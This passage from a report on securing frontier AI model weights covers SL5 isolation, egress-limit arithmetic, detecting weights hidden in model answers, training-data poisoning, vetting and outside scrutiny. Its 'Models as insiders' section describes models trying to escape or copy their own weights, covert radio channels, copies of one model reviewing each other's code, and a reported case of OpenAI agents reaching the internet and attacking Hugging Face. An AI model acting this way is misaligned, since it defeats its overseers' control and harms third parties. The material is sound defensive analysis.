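3. The program enters the enclave, where the AI chips check the signature and refuse to run anything unsigned.
4. The results leave through a connection whose hardware limits how much data can pass.

Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. This would especially burden researchers who study how a model works internally, because they need direct access to the weights and often choose each small experiment after seeing the result of the last. But experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run on confined machines in the outer network, and their code does not need a full human review.

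The physical rules are stricter than those for an ordinary secure room. The room has radio shielding, and the racks that process protected weights need their own. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies. Only people with the company's highest clearance may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two approvals. Requiring two people makes it hard for a dishonest employee to act alone, but it would not help if both relied on the same false display, as Bybit's executives did.

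Chips are a harder problem. The draft requires an AI chip to protect the weights even from the computer it is installed in, and current products fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection. Commercial designs also generally do not claim to withstand physical attack. A company that wants better chips has to ask for them years ahead, before the manufacturer fixes the design.

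The draft does not set a figure for the outgoing limit or decide whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It has a company's own security chief certify the rooms, but leaves open whether such a certificate means much. It also leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a state, even with two encryption devices. If none can, training one model across distant data centres could be expensive, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that staff could carry the updates between sites on drives once a day.

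Like RAND's scale, the draft rests on expert judgement and reports no tests of the complete design.

### The arithmetic of egress limits

An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a protected zone in a given time. If a file has size *M*, a thief can compress it by a factor *c*, and the cap is *E* per day, then removing it takes

*t* = *M* / (*c* × *E*)

days. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, a one-terabyte file takes 1,000 days, or 250 days if the thief compresses it fourfold. An intruder who controls every computer behind the cap still cannot go faster, provided that separate hardware enforces it.

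Defenders who assume fourfold compression may be too optimistic. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report compressing a small model 16-fold and restoring it with little loss of performance. That would reduce 1,000 days to about 62. They also argue that 100-fold compression may be possible, but this is based on measurements of larger models' weights, not on tests of a large model they had compressed and restored.

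Delay helps mainly by giving the defender more chances to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that takes *t* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵗ*. The table uses an invented *p* of 1 per cent and the cap of one gigabyte a day.

| Compression | Days to remove one terabyte | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
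| None | 1,000 | Less than 0.01 per cent |
| 4-fold | 250 | 8 per cent |
| 16-fold | 62 | 53 per cent |
| 100-fold | 10 | 90 per cent |

Better compression can therefore make a theft likely to succeed when it would otherwise have almost no chance. The company can respond by lowering its cap on outgoing data. To make a thief with 16-fold compression wait 1,000 days, it would have to set the cap at about 62 megabytes a day.

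A company with many customers cannot keep its egress limit low. A service that sends out four megabytes of text a second emits about 346 gigabytes a day, and its limit has to be at least that high. An intruder who could use the whole connection would then need only about three days to take a terabyte of weights, even without compression. An egress limit by itself protects weights only where the legitimate output is small, as it might be in an enclave that serves a few hundred researchers.

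RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be an extremely useful defence and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. Both could be right about different systems, since a popular chatbot sends out far more than an internal research model.

A chatbot service can work under a tighter upload limit if its legitimate output is compressed. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) proposes placing a copy of a weaker model, one whose theft the company could tolerate, on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict what the strong model will write, so only corrections to their predictions have to cross, and the outside copy reconstructs the full answer. If this reduced the text 100-fold, the service in the example would send out about 3.5 gigabytes a day,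 and a terabyte would take about 290 days.

Greenblatt considered 100-fold plausible but very uncertain, and noted a lack of security expertise. Greenblatt estimated about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance that a serious effort would at least add a useful line of defence.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It called these controls preliminary and gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. The company hopes eventually to set the limit low enough that stealing a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult. The work has already improved its ability to detect intrusions, because staff had to find out which data was leaving and why before they could set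 any limit. Anthropic also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights and other key assets on air-gapped networks.

### Checking the answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls a company's servers could hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the intruder could use those choices to encode data for an accomplice posing as a customer. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and the company cannot eliminate it without shutting down the service.

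*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit how much of a model's weights a compromised server can leak by hiding them in the model's answers. The model's word choices look random, but they depend on a starting number called a seed, which the company can record with each question and answer. A separate, isolated machine reruns the model on a random sample of these records, using the same seeds. If the server hasn't altered the answers, nearly all the words should match.

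The checking machine's output will not always match the original exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The machine therefore flags only words that these rounding differences would be unlikely to produce. To avoid detection, an intruder has to hide data within the small variations that rounding normally causes. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity for hidden data. For a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day, removing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

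The calculation gives a worst case that holds however clever the intruder's code is. But it assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs or the checking machine, and that the intruder has no other way to get data out, such as a developer's laptop or the timing of messages. Isolation has to make those assumptions true. In the earlier example of a service that emits a terabyte in three days, a 200-fold slowdown would stretch the theft to about 580 days, but 16-fold compression would cut that to 36. Staff who investigate alerts promptly would have time to stop the theft, but staff who dismiss them, as Target's did, might not.

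### Customers, training data and copies

The network in the SL5 draft contains nothing that the public can reach, so a company could not put a model there and also sell access to it over the internet. RAND made an exception for models in commercial use and recommended research into a special device for them. The device would resemble the hardware modules that hold signing keys. It would take in questions and return answers but never release the weights. It would also have the same weakness as those modules, because an intruder could use the model without stealing it, as the intruder at DigiNotar did with the signing keys.

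Anyone who can collect a model's answers can use them to train a copy, which is called distillation. RAND included this among its 38 routes. An egress limit helps little, because the answers are small and the company intends to send them out. Limiting the number of questions per account slows distillation, but an attacker can open many accounts. Brown and colleagues note that models made this way typically perform much worse than the original, so distillation is only a partial theft. A company can treat every answer as a secret only if it keeps the model entirely for its own use.

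Training creates a problem in the other direction, because a model learns from enormous amounts of outside data. ICANN can check the one small file that enters its ceremony against a fingerprint, but a company has no known-correct version of its training data to compare against. Someone may have planted text in that data that makes the finished model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input.

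Under the draft, outside data stays in a physically separate area while software screens it and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best screening available would not stop a sophisticated attacker. A one-way gateway would not help either, because the harmful text travels in the permitted direction.

The US standards body NIST also considers air gaps in its draft guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, published by the law firm Wiley, the guidance calls for physical air-gapping "sometimes", to keep training sets untainted and legally compliant. An air gap can help with this by making clean data harder to alter, but it cannot be used to check whether the data was clean when it arrived.

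### Know-how

Weights are large and a company can gather them in a few places, while the ideas behind them, such as a more efficient way to train a model, are small and scattered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) extends the earlier framework to these ideas. It identifies 44 routes by which an idea could leak and defines another five levels of protection.

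Such ideas are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of progress could get the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

A few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to reveal an idea. Experts therefore rated routes that rely on people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Even without a spy, employees can accidentally reveal too much at a conference or a party, and egress limits do not prevent this.

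The main defence is compartmentalisation. At the first two levels, this is little more than good office practice. The third level adds formal secrecy labels, a programme to detect insider threats and a segmented network. At the top two levels, staff might have to work in isolated, shielded buildings and accept limits on travel, remote work and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level for every company. A company could, for instance, aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas.

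That combination may be sensible for many companies. Restricting researchers as severely as the top levels require would slow them down, as compartments slowed the Manhattan Project's scientists. Any researcher who understands the whole method could still give it away, as Klaus Fuchs did.

### Models as insiders

A model may try to escape or to sabotage the company's work. The SL5 draft classes a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat, but this first version contains no measures specific to it. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to also protect against much of this threat. An egress limit, for example, applies equally to a spy and to a model that tries to copy its own weights. The draft also calls for shielded racks partly because an advanced model could use its computer's radio emissions to communicate, much as the malware in the Ben-Gurion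 experiments did.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server that supplied software packages, and attacked Hugging Face. The outer air gap of an SL5 network would have prevented the attack, because the server would have had no outside connection. The agents could still have taken over the server, left one another messages and moved through OpenAI's internal systems.

Other defences depend on the insider being human. A two-person rule, for example, works because a spy cannot easily recruit the second person. But AI companies increasingly use models both to write code and to check it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude was helping to review routine changes to the company's software. If copies of one model write and review a program before a tired employee approves it for signing, the company may have much less independent checking than its procedure is meant to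 provide. A developer that relies on signed code to contain a model therefore needs reviewers that the model cannot influence, either people or a different, well-understood system.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Capable models already run on isolated networks. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year, under an agreement with OpenAI to install its reasoning models there. According to NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, the work began on that network.

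The arrangement works because the users are inside the boundary with the model and do not need to send its answers to the public. The laboratory also had decades of experience running classified computers.

Venado is weaker evidence about protecting weights. OpenAI was also selling access to o3 at the time, so copies ran on internet-connected servers that a thief could target instead of Los Alamos. The isolation mainly protected the laboratory's secrets. The laboratory also didn't have to train o3 there, and training is the stage that needs the most outside data and the most frequent code changes. Venado shows that a finished model can be useful behind an air gap, but developing a company's next model there would be much harder.

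### Whether companies would accept the delay

Sceptics expect AI companies to reject serious isolation, or to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's findings partly support this view. RAND warned that even SL4 requires companies to give up much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

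The Task Force replies that companies need not work this way yet. It wants them to have the option by 2028 or 2029 of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to. (SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months.) For now, a company would make only the preparations that take a long time, such as constructing suitable buildings, ordering better chips and setting up a vetting programme. These cost money, but most researchers could carry on as before.

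This deals well with the burden of isolation today, but it postpones the decision to switch. A company would have to slow its research just as its models became able to speed it up, when even a short lead over competitors might seem most valuable. Maersk budgeted for network divisions, but its managers never built them. The SL5 Task Force itself thinks that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research.

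Isolation also cannot undo an earlier theft. If spies are already in an AI company's systems, staff could carry the spies' malware into the isolated network along with the company's own code. A company that plans to switch in six months therefore has to protect its present systems well enough to keep its secrets from being stolen before then.

### Vetting and help from the state

Isolation makes security depend more on the people who still have access, and a private company can learn only a limited amount about them. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Under it, every employee fills in a form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, and the company interviews people who know the candidates for the most sensitive posts. But the company can use only sources legally open to private employers. Laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely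 it can monitor staff, and the draft has no settled method for screening foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest vetting the private sector can feasibly do, but are not sure it is enough. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. RAND similarly wrote in 2024 that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place.

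Governments can help with more than vetting. Only the US government and its contractors can get encryption devices certified to the NSA's highest standard or use the US programme that accredits trusted chip factories. Intelligence agencies also know about methods of attack that companies have never seen. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

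State clearance did not stop Fuchs, Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, however, so a company would still need to limit what each cleared person can copy. Government help also gives the government influence over the company, for instance over whom it may employ. And it does little for a developer that fears its own country's intelligence services. RAND notes that such a developer would find its weights considerably harder to protect.

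### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Isolation can also hide a company's mistakes. The public learned about the break-in at Hugging Face partly because the victim was outside OpenAI and announced it. If the same agents had attacked only internal systems on an air-gapped network, OpenAI might have been the only one to know. Secrecy around the NSA's phone-records programme had a similar effect.

A company can admit outside examiners while keeping its data inside. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. It compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

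The same arrangement could work on an isolated network, because an evaluator's report is much smaller than a model and would fit easily under an egress limit. But under the SL5 draft's rules, anyone without the company's highest clearance needs a constant escort, and the company logs everything they do. An evaluator who accepts an escort is watched by the company they are examining, and one who applies for clearance depends on that company to grant it. A government or another independent body could clear evaluators instead, so that a company could not keep out a critic by calling them a security risk.
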